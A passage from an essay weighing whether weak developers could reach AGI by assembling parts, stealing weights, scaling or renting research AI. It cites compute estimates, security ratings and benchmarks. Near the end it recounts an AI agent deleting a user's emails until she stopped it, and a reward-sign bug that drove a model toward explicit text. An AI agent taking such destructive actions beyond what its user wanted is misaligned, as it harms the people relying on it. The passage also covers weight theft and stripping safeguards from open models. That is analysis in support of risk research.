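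Dettmers wrote software that replaced each wrong name with the closest real one, which raised the score to 7%. The model also left out the marks that end a command. Adding them automatically raised the score to 14%, and further repairs took it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. He improved the connections between the parts without changing the model. A less skilled developer with the same parts might have kept scoring near zero and concluded that small models were useless for this work.

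But this kind of skill can become unnecessary. Alibaba later released Qwen 3, which produced mostly correct commands without such repairs, and Dettmers found that he was now short of training data instead. A developer who had waited for Qwen 3 would not have needed the repairs.

The project also didn't need a team of veterans. Ethan Shen, who did much of the work, had never built a coding agent before he joined as an intern. Dettmers says that within a couple of months, Shen often understood what made agents work better than other researchers he talked to did. But Dettmers also calls him exceptionally good, and Shen had an expert mentor, so his success doesn't show that an average programmer could have done the same.

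Parts that work separately can fail when combined. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and if each pair has a 95% chance of working together, the chance that all of them do is only about 10%. If each part only has to fit a shared standard, also with a 95% chance, the figure rises to about 60%. AI developers have several such standards, including a common format for sending requests to a model.

Connecting SERA to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, was still difficult. Their commands did not match, and small differences in spacing or file names could send SERA into a loop of rechecking edits it had already made. These faults were hard to notice without special tests. The team wrote and published a translation program to deal with them, so a new user can now connect the two with a line or two of code. Integration takes skill the first time, but the people who do it can then share the result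 for others to use as another part.

A recipe may also stop working when one part changes. Training on SWE-smith, an earlier set of examples, raised an agent based on Qwen 2.5 to 32.6%, but the same method reached only about 25% with the newer Qwen 3. A developer who followed the recipe with the better model would have built a worse agent, and would have needed some understanding to work out why.

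### Limits that come with the parts

An assembled system usually cannot do much that its parts could not. SERA was trained on examples from GLM-4.6 and still scored eleven points below it. Shen and colleagues write that a model trained this way is largely limited by the model that produced the examples. They add that frontier developers, who have no stronger model to copy, may need reinforcement learning to improve further. If the same limit applies to general ability, nobody can assemble the first AGI by distilling weaker models.

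When the team trained Qwen only on examples from Django, a widely used program for building websites, it slightly exceeded the limit, solving 52.2% of the Django problems against 51.2% for the GLM model that had written the examples. But the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and on a third program, Sphinx, the trained model did worse than its source.

*How to Train Your Little Dragon* provides a much clearer exception. It describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained to write and speed up GPU programs, first on records of an automatic search for faster programs and then by running its own attempts. When asked to improve an existing program, the model produced a correct version at least twice as fast 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the large commercial models on this measure, did so 17% of the time.

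So a small model can greatly outperform the best general ones when a computer can check its answers. But the task was extremely narrow, and a program's speed is easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable automatic test for whether a scientific project was worth starting.

Some necessary parts may also not exist yet, or may belong to companies that keep them private. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested how well AI agents work in a team. The best closed model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.9. Open-weight models held the record until July 2026, but closed models set every later record. A developer can rent a closed model, but its owner can refuse some requests, close the account or notice what the developer is building.

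The strongest reply to the assembly objection is that some of the necessary parts don't exist yet, but that reply holds only while they are missing. Arthur observes in *DOES TECHNOLOGY EVOLVE?* (2009) that most new technologies serve only their own purpose and that a few become building blocks for others. Language models are plainly among the few, and each better one that is released leaves every developer who uses it with fewer parts to discover.

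### Downloading or stealing a finished system

Assembly is trivial if the part is itself a finished AGI. In the q^N model, no pieces remain to be found, so the chance of success is 100% whatever the developer's q. Someone who obtained a dangerous system this way could use it even if they could not have discovered any of the ideas behind it.

A thief would still need chips and enough skill to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it would take a few more. That is only slightly more chips than the SERA team started with. The thief might also have to recreate some of the private software that runs the model, but this is far less work than training the model.

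The company that makes such a system could release its weights openly. Once people have copied them, the company can't take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced this kind of release.

Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect, against the company's wishes. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting model weights. The scale comes from RAND, an American research institute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers, which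 only levels 4 and 5 are meant to do.

The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic had written in August that defending against sophisticated insiders, or against states using previously unknown software flaws, was "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no leading developer met that standard. The companies' exact ratings are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that a capable state might succeed.

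In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen recommends cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These protections could make new models harder and slower to develop, so a company in a close race has a reason to put them off.

If the level 3 rating is roughly right, theft currently helps mainly a few capable states, some of which already have strong AI developers. The thousands of weak developers would benefit only if a thief passed the weights on. However, the independent-discovery argument does not apply to theft, because a thief can run AGI without being able to make it.

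### What the missing abilities will cost

No AGI is available to download or steal yet, so the cost of adding the abilities that current models lack matters a lot. Each ability might require a training run ten times as expensive as the last, or a small group might be able to add it to an existing model for a few thousand dollars, as the SERA team did with programming.

The history of the largest models suggests the higher price. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a leading model cost about $100 million to train, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the figure would reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Other researchers found that training costs had been growing about 2.4 times a year, or tenfold in a little over two and a half years. Three tenfold increases from $5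 billion would bring the price to $5 trillion. Almost every developer would drop out long before the price got that high, no matter how many ideas it had read about.

If five missing abilities cost $5,000 each, by contrast, the total is $25,000. Thousands of university groups and many individuals could pay that, and only the difficulty of the ideas would stop them.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites DeepSeek's R1, reportedly trained for under $6 million, as evidence that high spending buys little lasting advantage. But that figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek had the o1 announcement to guide it.

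The same caution applies to *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model that researchers trained from scratch on gaming graphics cards. They estimate that about $4,400 is enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024, whereas reproducing the somewhat larger SmolLM3 by its original method would cost more than $700,000. The falling cost of reproducing old abilities suggests that cost will not keep weak developers out permanently, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of producing an ability for the first time.

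SERA, R1 and the GPU-programming model each started from a model that could nearly do the task, and each had either a stronger model to copy or an automatic way to check answers. For an ability that AGI needs but no model has yet, there is no stronger model to copy. A small group might still add that ability cheaply if a computer can check the results, as with mathematics and much of programming. Judgement in projects that take years to succeed or fail looks much harder to add this way, because the feedback is slow and people disagree about it.

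The missing abilities seem more likely to vary in price than to be all expensive or all cheap. Suppose that one costs $10 billion and four others cost $5,000 each. Only a handful of developers can afford all five. But if one of them pays for the expensive ability and its model is then released or stolen, everyone else needs just $20,000 and the skill to add the other four. High costs therefore keep small developers out only until a rich developer's model is released or stolen.

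## Reaching AGI by search, scale or accident

The q^N model also assumes that a developer finds each piece by working it out. But people have often made something work before anyone could explain why it worked. A developer might likewise build AGI without understanding the ideas behind it, by a lucky accident, by testing so many designs that one succeeds, or by scaling up a known method until new abilities appear.

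### Luck, and trial and error

Luck alone has almost no chance of working when many things have to be right at once. Suppose a design involves twenty choices with ten options each, only one combination works, and a failed test gives no clue about what was wrong. A developer testing a million of the 10^20 combinations every second would need about 1.6 million years on average. If each right choice instead makes the system slightly better, the developer can settle the choices one at a time and needs at most 200 tests. Search without understanding is therefore practical mainly when the developer can see partial successes.

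An accident is more likely to supply one of the pieces needed for AGI than all of them. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it, but penicillin became a usable medicine only after a team at Oxford learned, more than ten years later, to purify it. A lucky find has much the same effect as a disclosure, and helps most when a developer already has nearly everything else.

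Trial and error is more dependable because a developer can pay for more trials. If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a piece, a thousand trials give a 0.1% chance and a million give 63%. A developer with enough computers can therefore have a high q for a piece that none of its staff could work out.

But the developer also pays for the failed trials. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) describes an evolutionary search for programs that recognise images, and its total for the computation used includes training and testing every program the search built. A thousand trials cost $5 million at $5,000 each, but would cost $1 trillion at $1 billion each. Developers usually avoid this expense by trying ideas on small models first, which works only if an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one.

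### The evolution argument

Evolution is the usual evidence that search can produce intelligence without understanding it. Natural selection produced human minds without any theory of how minds work or any goal of creating them. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from this that human-level AI is feasible.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution produced intelligence blindly, which shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by their own methods. In the second, sufficiently fast computers could rerun something like evolution and get a similar result. Only the rerun would let a developer succeed without insight, and it would need an enormous amount of computation.

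Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They put the number of neurons in all insects at about 10^24 and multiplied it by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in a one-year computer run would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation was. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16 operations per second. They concluded that even another century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

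In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated a total of about 10^41 operations. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by 10^25 operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at once. The second figure assumes that the average ancestor was tiny, with 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm. Shulman and Bostrom's range is roughly 10^38 to 10^51 operations over the year, so Cotra's figure is towards the low end. Cotra also estimated that training AlphaStar, a game-playing program, took 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. At that price, 10^41 operations would have cost a trillion trillion dollars.

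A deliberate search could need much less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and it often favoured animals that needed less food over cleverer ones. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might cut the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to narrow that range. A cut of 15 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^26 operations, about a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

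The estimate could also be too low. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) accepts that rerunning evolution would very probably work, but disputes how Cotra counted the computation needed. Simulated animals need a world to live in, and simulating that world in detail could take far more computation than simulating their brains. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the world would need much detail, since a series of artificial tests might select for intelligence better than a realistic jungle.

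Cotra was about 90% confident that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough with 2020 methods, but gave only a 10% chance that the requirement was close to the evolution estimate. Cotra put most of the remaining probability on routes that need less computation. The evolution estimate therefore supports the claim that AGI is possible more than the claim that a weak developer could find it by brute force.

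### Whether evolution was lucky

Even 10^41 operations might not be enough, for a reason central to Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Everyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. That would be true whether intelligence arose on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. If evolving intelligence took that much luck, a developer who repeated evolution's search once would almost certainly fail.

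Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so the mere existence of humans is no evidence of how often it does so. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. That strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since observers would then exist on many more planets. But under the same rule, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this objectionable.

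Evidence from other animals depends less on the choice of rule. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain the octopuses' intelligence. These cases suggest that evolving a fairly intelligent animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard. However, all of these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and none reached the human level.

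Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet may have only about one billion left before it becomes too hot for complex life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that observers should expect to appear this late if their evolution needed a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole life of the planet. In this model, the time left over is roughly the total divided by one more than the number of hard steps, so one billion years left out of five implies about four steps. The steps also tend to be spread out, so at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Much of the luck in the evolution of intelligence may therefore have been in steps that AI developers don't have to reproduce, such as the first complex cells.

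Biologists and physicists still dispute whether there were any hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used the dates of four major transitions, allowed for the selection effect, and found that such transitions probably take longer than the Earth will last, perhaps by many powers of ten. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that no step was especially unlikely and that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable. It does not claim to have refuted Carter. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) defends his model and points out that hard steps would also explain why nobody has seen aliens.

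A participant in the forum discussion *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* estimated how much this luck matters for computation. With N hard steps, the chance of success rises with the Nth power of the time available, so doubling the time multiplies a small chance by 2^N. Suppose that life on a given planet had one chance in 10^20 of producing intelligence. With ten hard steps, evolution would probably have succeeded given about a hundred times as long. With four, it would have needed 100,000 times as long, and with one, 10^20 times as long. The correction to Cotra's figure could therefore be anywhere from modest to enormous, depending on the number of hard steps.

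### What the Wright brothers had

AI developers can study brains and measure what happens when they change a design, and they do not have to start with worms. People on both sides compare building AI to flight. Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown heavy things could fly long before people managed it, and the reader in the EURISKO thread who defended building AI without theory cited the first aeroplanes.

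The Wright brothers relied on some theory and a lot of measurement. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated with an existing formula, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They found that one constant in the formula, which engineers had used for more than a century, was much too large. They did not have the mathematical theory of how a wing generates lift, which other people worked out separately. So they didn't need a full explanation of flight, but they didn't succeed by accident either, because they could predict fairly accurately from their measurements how a new wing would perform.

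It is uncertain whether AI developers can get further than tables. In Azerbayev's *A Dialogue on AGI*, two characters argue about whether people could work out the algorithm for intelligence contained in the human genome. Gottfried puts the chance at 95%, because programmers routinely design complicated systems from first principles. Edmund puts it at 1%, because evolution never selected the brain's design for being easy to understand. He concludes that machines will have to find such an algorithm by learning from huge amounts of data. If Edmund is right, a lack of insight doesn't put weak developers at a particular disadvantage, because strong developers don't understand intelligence either and are only ahead in having more computers.

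### Abilities that appear with size

Scaling up a known method has worked far better than luck or simulated evolution. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, but reported in 2020 that the full model added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. A version one-thirteenth the size rarely got the sums right.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that language models began to show signs of abstract reasoning more easily than most people would have predicted ten or fifteen years earlier. Even Yudkowsky, who expected such reasoning to be fairly easy to develop, had thought its developers would need some understanding of how thinking works. This is the best evidence that a developer can skip pieces the q^N model treats as essential.

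OpenAI did have evidence to guide it, though. Before it published GPT-3, its researchers had measured how prediction errors fall as a model gets larger and trains on more text. These patterns, called scaling laws, serve much the same purpose as the Wrights' tables. Researchers can use them to predict how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but not whether it will be able to add numbers.

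Smooth improvement can also produce a jump in ability. To add two numbers correctly, a model has to get every digit of the answer right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 59%. Someone who looked only at complete answers would see little progress for a long time and then a great deal. Measuring accuracy on each digit would give an earlier warning, but only to someone who already knew which ability to watch.

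Overall progress has been fairly regular. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that AI's basic methods haven't changed in a way that would upset them. It identifies only two sharp changes of pace, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in the length of tasks that models could do. Cotra's central date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because training efficiency improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about the trend and still be decades off about when it will reach AGI.

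### Ideas that only pay off at large scale

The source of that efficiency matters for small developers. One earlier study estimated that training a language model to a given standard took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gain to particular ideas. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and changed one feature at a time to see how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements cut computation by less than half. Altogether, the modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of network before 2017, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

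They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When they extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. With a very small budget, the total might be only about twentyfold, less than the gain from a decade of cheaper chips.

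The large figures are extrapolations from scaling experiments in which no Transformer had more than 29 million parameters. A small error in the trend would become a large one over so many powers of ten. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed ideas suited to large models because they were building larger models. If chips had been scarce, they might have found ideas that help small models.

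If the finding is roughly right, publishing an idea helps rich developers far more than poor ones. Anyone could read about the Transformer in 2017, but developers training tiny models gained perhaps a factor of ten from it, while the leaders eventually gained a factor of hundreds. This supports the claim that disclosure does little for most developers, although the reason is their small budgets rather than a lack of other ideas.

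Scale also makes discovery easier. An idea that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small-scale test, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some valuable ideas make small models worse. A small developer might have such an idea, test it and discard it. A developer's q therefore depends on its computing power as well as its people.

### Compute as a substitute and as a barrier

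A developer that lacks a key method can often make up for it by spending more on computation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer unaware of the Transformer could have matched its performance by using about 352 times as much computation on an LSTM. If the Transformer cost $10 million to train, the LSTM would cost about $3.5 billion, which only a rich developer could afford. But a larger budget doesn't help if the developer needs an ability that no known method produces at any scale.

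How far developers could get by spending more depends on how much computation AGI needs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rough central estimate of 10^36.5 operations from Cotra's work, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computation in leading training runs has since grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and each operation has become about three times as useful each year, so effective computation has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year.

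At that rate, training runs would reach the equivalent of 10^33 operations in about 2030, 10^36.5 in 2033 and 10^41 in about 2038. The highest estimate is a hundred million times the lowest, but its date is only eight years later. This is a strong point in favour of reaching AGI by scale, because scaling doesn't require anyone to have a deep new idea. But this calculation assumes that spending keeps growing this fast. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency gains would also slow when the growth in computation did.

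The same growth keeps nearly everyone else out, since only a few companies and states can pay the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei forecast for a leading model. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models with small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier if the field shares some progress in methods, though companies that keep their innovations secret could slow this considerably. The need for compute therefore delays developers with small budgets, probably by years, but doesn't exclude them permanently.

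### A small team with a new idea

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this barrier applies to the current method and not to AGI in general. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become AGI, however large they get, and that someone will eventually discover a much simpler and more powerful way for machines to learn.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into the genome, which Cotra puts at about 750 megabytes, and people with that same design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes guesses that training an AGI of this kind from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card. He expects that once the method did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would produce an AI far better than people at nearly everything. Tens of thousands of developers around the world could then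 train one.

That would be close to the worst case for the independent-discovery argument. Nearly all the difficulty would be in one piece, as in the earlier example where publishing the hard piece raised a developer's chance of AGI from 0.8% to 83%. Byrnes is therefore most worried about researchers who experiment with small models and put their papers and code online, and he thinks governments watching large data centres would hardly notice them. His scenario doesn't involve AGI by accident, however, because somebody must still have the insight, and only people who come later can build AGI without having it themselves.

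The estimate of one graphics card is the weakest part. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over 32 years of growing up and learning. A card performing 10^14 a second would need about 300 years to match that total. Byrnes must therefore believe that the brain's learning takes far less computation than Cotra assumed, and he says his figure rests largely on his opinions about what the brain is computing.

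Cotra gave only a 5% chance that AGI would need about as much computation as a human lifetime, partly because several companies could already afford it and none had succeeded. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even when they are worth a lot of money. He mentions wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. But he concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable.

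The continued success of scaling is also evidence against Byrnes's view, but only weak evidence, since a better method could exist whether or not the current one works. If researchers mostly develop ideas that suit large models because they have large computers, they may have neglected the kind of idea he has in mind. His scenario seems less likely than AGI from a big company, but it is hard to rule out, and a single publication could then do enormous harm.

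### Capable developers who make careless mistakes

A company can be excellent at training large models without understanding them or handling them carefully. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, there is therefore less reason to hope that its builders will know what they are doing than if AGI requires many difficult discoveries. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 essay, argues that people who study AI risk pay too little attention to incompetence.

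Its examples come from leading companies. At OpenAI, a code change reversed the sign of a reward during training. People had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the training pushed the model to write it in response to everything. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages.

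These accidents changed what an already capable system did without making it more capable, so they are poor evidence that somebody could create AGI by mistake. They are much better evidence that a developer who reaches AGI by scaling could give it the wrong goals by mistake and find out too late.

The essay also suggests that AI systems only slightly better than people could do catastrophic damage if humans helped them and governments ignored the warnings. A company might refuse to use a safety method because it raised costs by 2%, or its technical secrets might leak to a group that took no precautions. The essay does not estimate how likely any of this is. One commenter replied that if AI cannot rapidly improve itself, a disaster is more likely to wreck chip factories and halt AI research than to kill everyone.

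If weaker systems are dangerous enough, a developer needs fewer pieces to cause a catastrophe. Suppose fifteen particular pieces are enough instead of twenty. A developer with q = 0.8 then has a 3.5% chance of finding them all instead of 1.2%. At q = 0.5 the chance rises about thirtyfold, but only to 0.003%.

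## AI systems that supply the missing discoveries

The independent-discovery argument assumes that nobody will give a developer all the pieces that are still secret or unknown. An AI system that can do research might supply them. A developer that rents such a system gets outside help, much as if it had hired a team of scientists, and may need to discover almost nothing itself. The developer mainly needs money, access to the system, and enough understanding to recognise a good answer.

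Suppose the AI has a probability *a* of finding each of twenty missing pieces, and the developer's own people also look for them. If the two succeed independently, a piece stays missing only when both fail to find it, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − a). The chance of finding all twenty is then:

| Developer's own q | Without AI | With an AI at a = 0.5 | With an AI at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
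| 0.1 | practically zero | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 60% | 90% |

With the better AI, a developer at q = 0.5 does as well as a developer at q = 0.95 without one. The developer at q = 0.1, who had no realistic chance before, has about one chance in seven.

But developers who rent the same AI will tend to miss the same pieces. Suppose the AI always finds eighteen of the twenty and never finds the other two. A developer at q = 0.5 must find those two itself, so it has a 25% chance of AGI. Publishing one of the eighteen does nothing for a developer who has the AI, while publishing one of the other two doubles that developer's chance to 50%. Research AI would therefore make it less harmful to disclose most pieces, but much more harmful to disclose the few that the AI can't find.

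### With and without hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) compares what AI systems discover alone with what they can do after reading about a discovery. Its tasks come from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. In less than a year, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code for every record. In each of 19 tasks, an AI agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. If the old record was ten minutes and the new one was eight, an agent that reached nine minutes would have recovered 50% of the improvement.

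Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents descriptions of the improvement. The ranges below cover five ways of organising the agent's search:

| Hint | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek's R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description in ordinary prose | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short imitation of a research paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps | 40–43% | 7–20% |
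| All of these together | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Prose helped o3-mini much less than a near-code outline did, which matches what happened with EURISKO. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its attempts at complicated changes introduced bugs. A weak developer who reads about a piece could waste time in the same way.

These results count slightly against Cohen and Levinthal's view that learning and discovering are nearly the same ability, because o3-mini made the best use of hints but did slightly worse than the other models when no hints were given.

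In the main test, agents always started from code that people had already improved. When o3-mini had all the hints but had to build on its own earlier attempts, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Small failures accumulated, as they might for a developer trying to follow a long series of papers.

The scores could be too high, because the models may have seen some of the winning code during training. The scores are also old, since all the models date from early 2025, and later models are much better at a closely related task.

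### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training text for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the task details secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then chooses another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

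Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and AI programmer, and were paid to read about the subject beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as this expert standard. That means it needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between tasks. OpenAI's o1, from about the same time as o3-mini, scored 0.07, so the speedrunning results are probably a poor guide to current models.

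An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip and the AI programmer, while an expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A developer could buy 32 Opus 5.5 attempts for the price of one expert attempt, and wouldn't need to hire a programmer. When an earlier model, Opus 4.8, did its own programming, it was about as efficient as when it worked through a separate AI programmer, and cost about half as much.

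Spending more on each attempt may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments were running, which raised the total cost by 53%. The model became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

These problems are small and well-defined. A submission usually takes less than ten minutes to score, and the model can see its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores in four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real research often lacks a clear score, and a developer who cannot judge the results would then depend on the AI's own judgement, which has known weaknesses. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck, while the strongest human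 experts measured how much results varied by luck and ignored improvements smaller than that.

The test also doesn't measure how well models choose which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to measuring this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models choose the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, with 60%, while random guessing would score 50%. Models' judgement about what to study therefore seems to lag well behind their judgement about how to study it. But even experienced researchers disagree about proposals, and nobody carried out the research to see who was right.

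### Did the models invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Some only adjusted a known recipe, while others combined published methods or changed the structure of one. No submission counted as invented, which required at least one structural part that did not exist in the literature. A further search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, found no inventions either.

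The experts did not invent anything in this sense either. About 20% of their submissions adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. A few days with one chip may not be enough to invent something, or these tasks may not require it. The judge, another Claude model, may also have missed something.

If the pieces missing for AGI are mostly new combinations of published methods, as Arthur's account of invention would suggest, developers can already pay for an AI that is good at finding such combinations on a small scale. TasteVal provides no evidence that current models could supply a part that has no precedent, if AGI needs one.

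### Help with practical skills

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can also supply some of the tacit knowledge that a software developer lacks, but a person in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the full series of laboratory tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

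Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old. But the result suggests, as do the nuclear cases, that good written advice does not quickly replace practice. This limit applies to AI developers mainly where they have to build or repair equipment, because the AI can type the commands itself for most of the work of training a model.

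### Rediscovering what people already found

The best test of whether AI can supply a missing discovery would be to ask a model for one that people later made, but current models have usually been trained on texts that describe it. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training models only on old texts.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes several attempts. They follow a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a model on everything known by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then prompted it with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift and with descriptions of experimental results that had puzzled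 physicists. One output described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the output imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the problem.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on English texts from before 1931. Given some examples of computer programs, it could write a few very simple ones, although its training texts contained nothing about digital computers. In its best solution, it took a program that encoded a message and changed a plus sign to a minus sign to make one that decoded it.

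These failures are weak evidence about the best current models. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were still working towards a vintage model as capable as GPT-3, which was then almost six years old. Many of their old texts also contained scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into the training data. Old books have modern introductions, and some documents are misdated. Despite filtering, the talkie model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its developers also used current Claude models to train it to hold a conversation.

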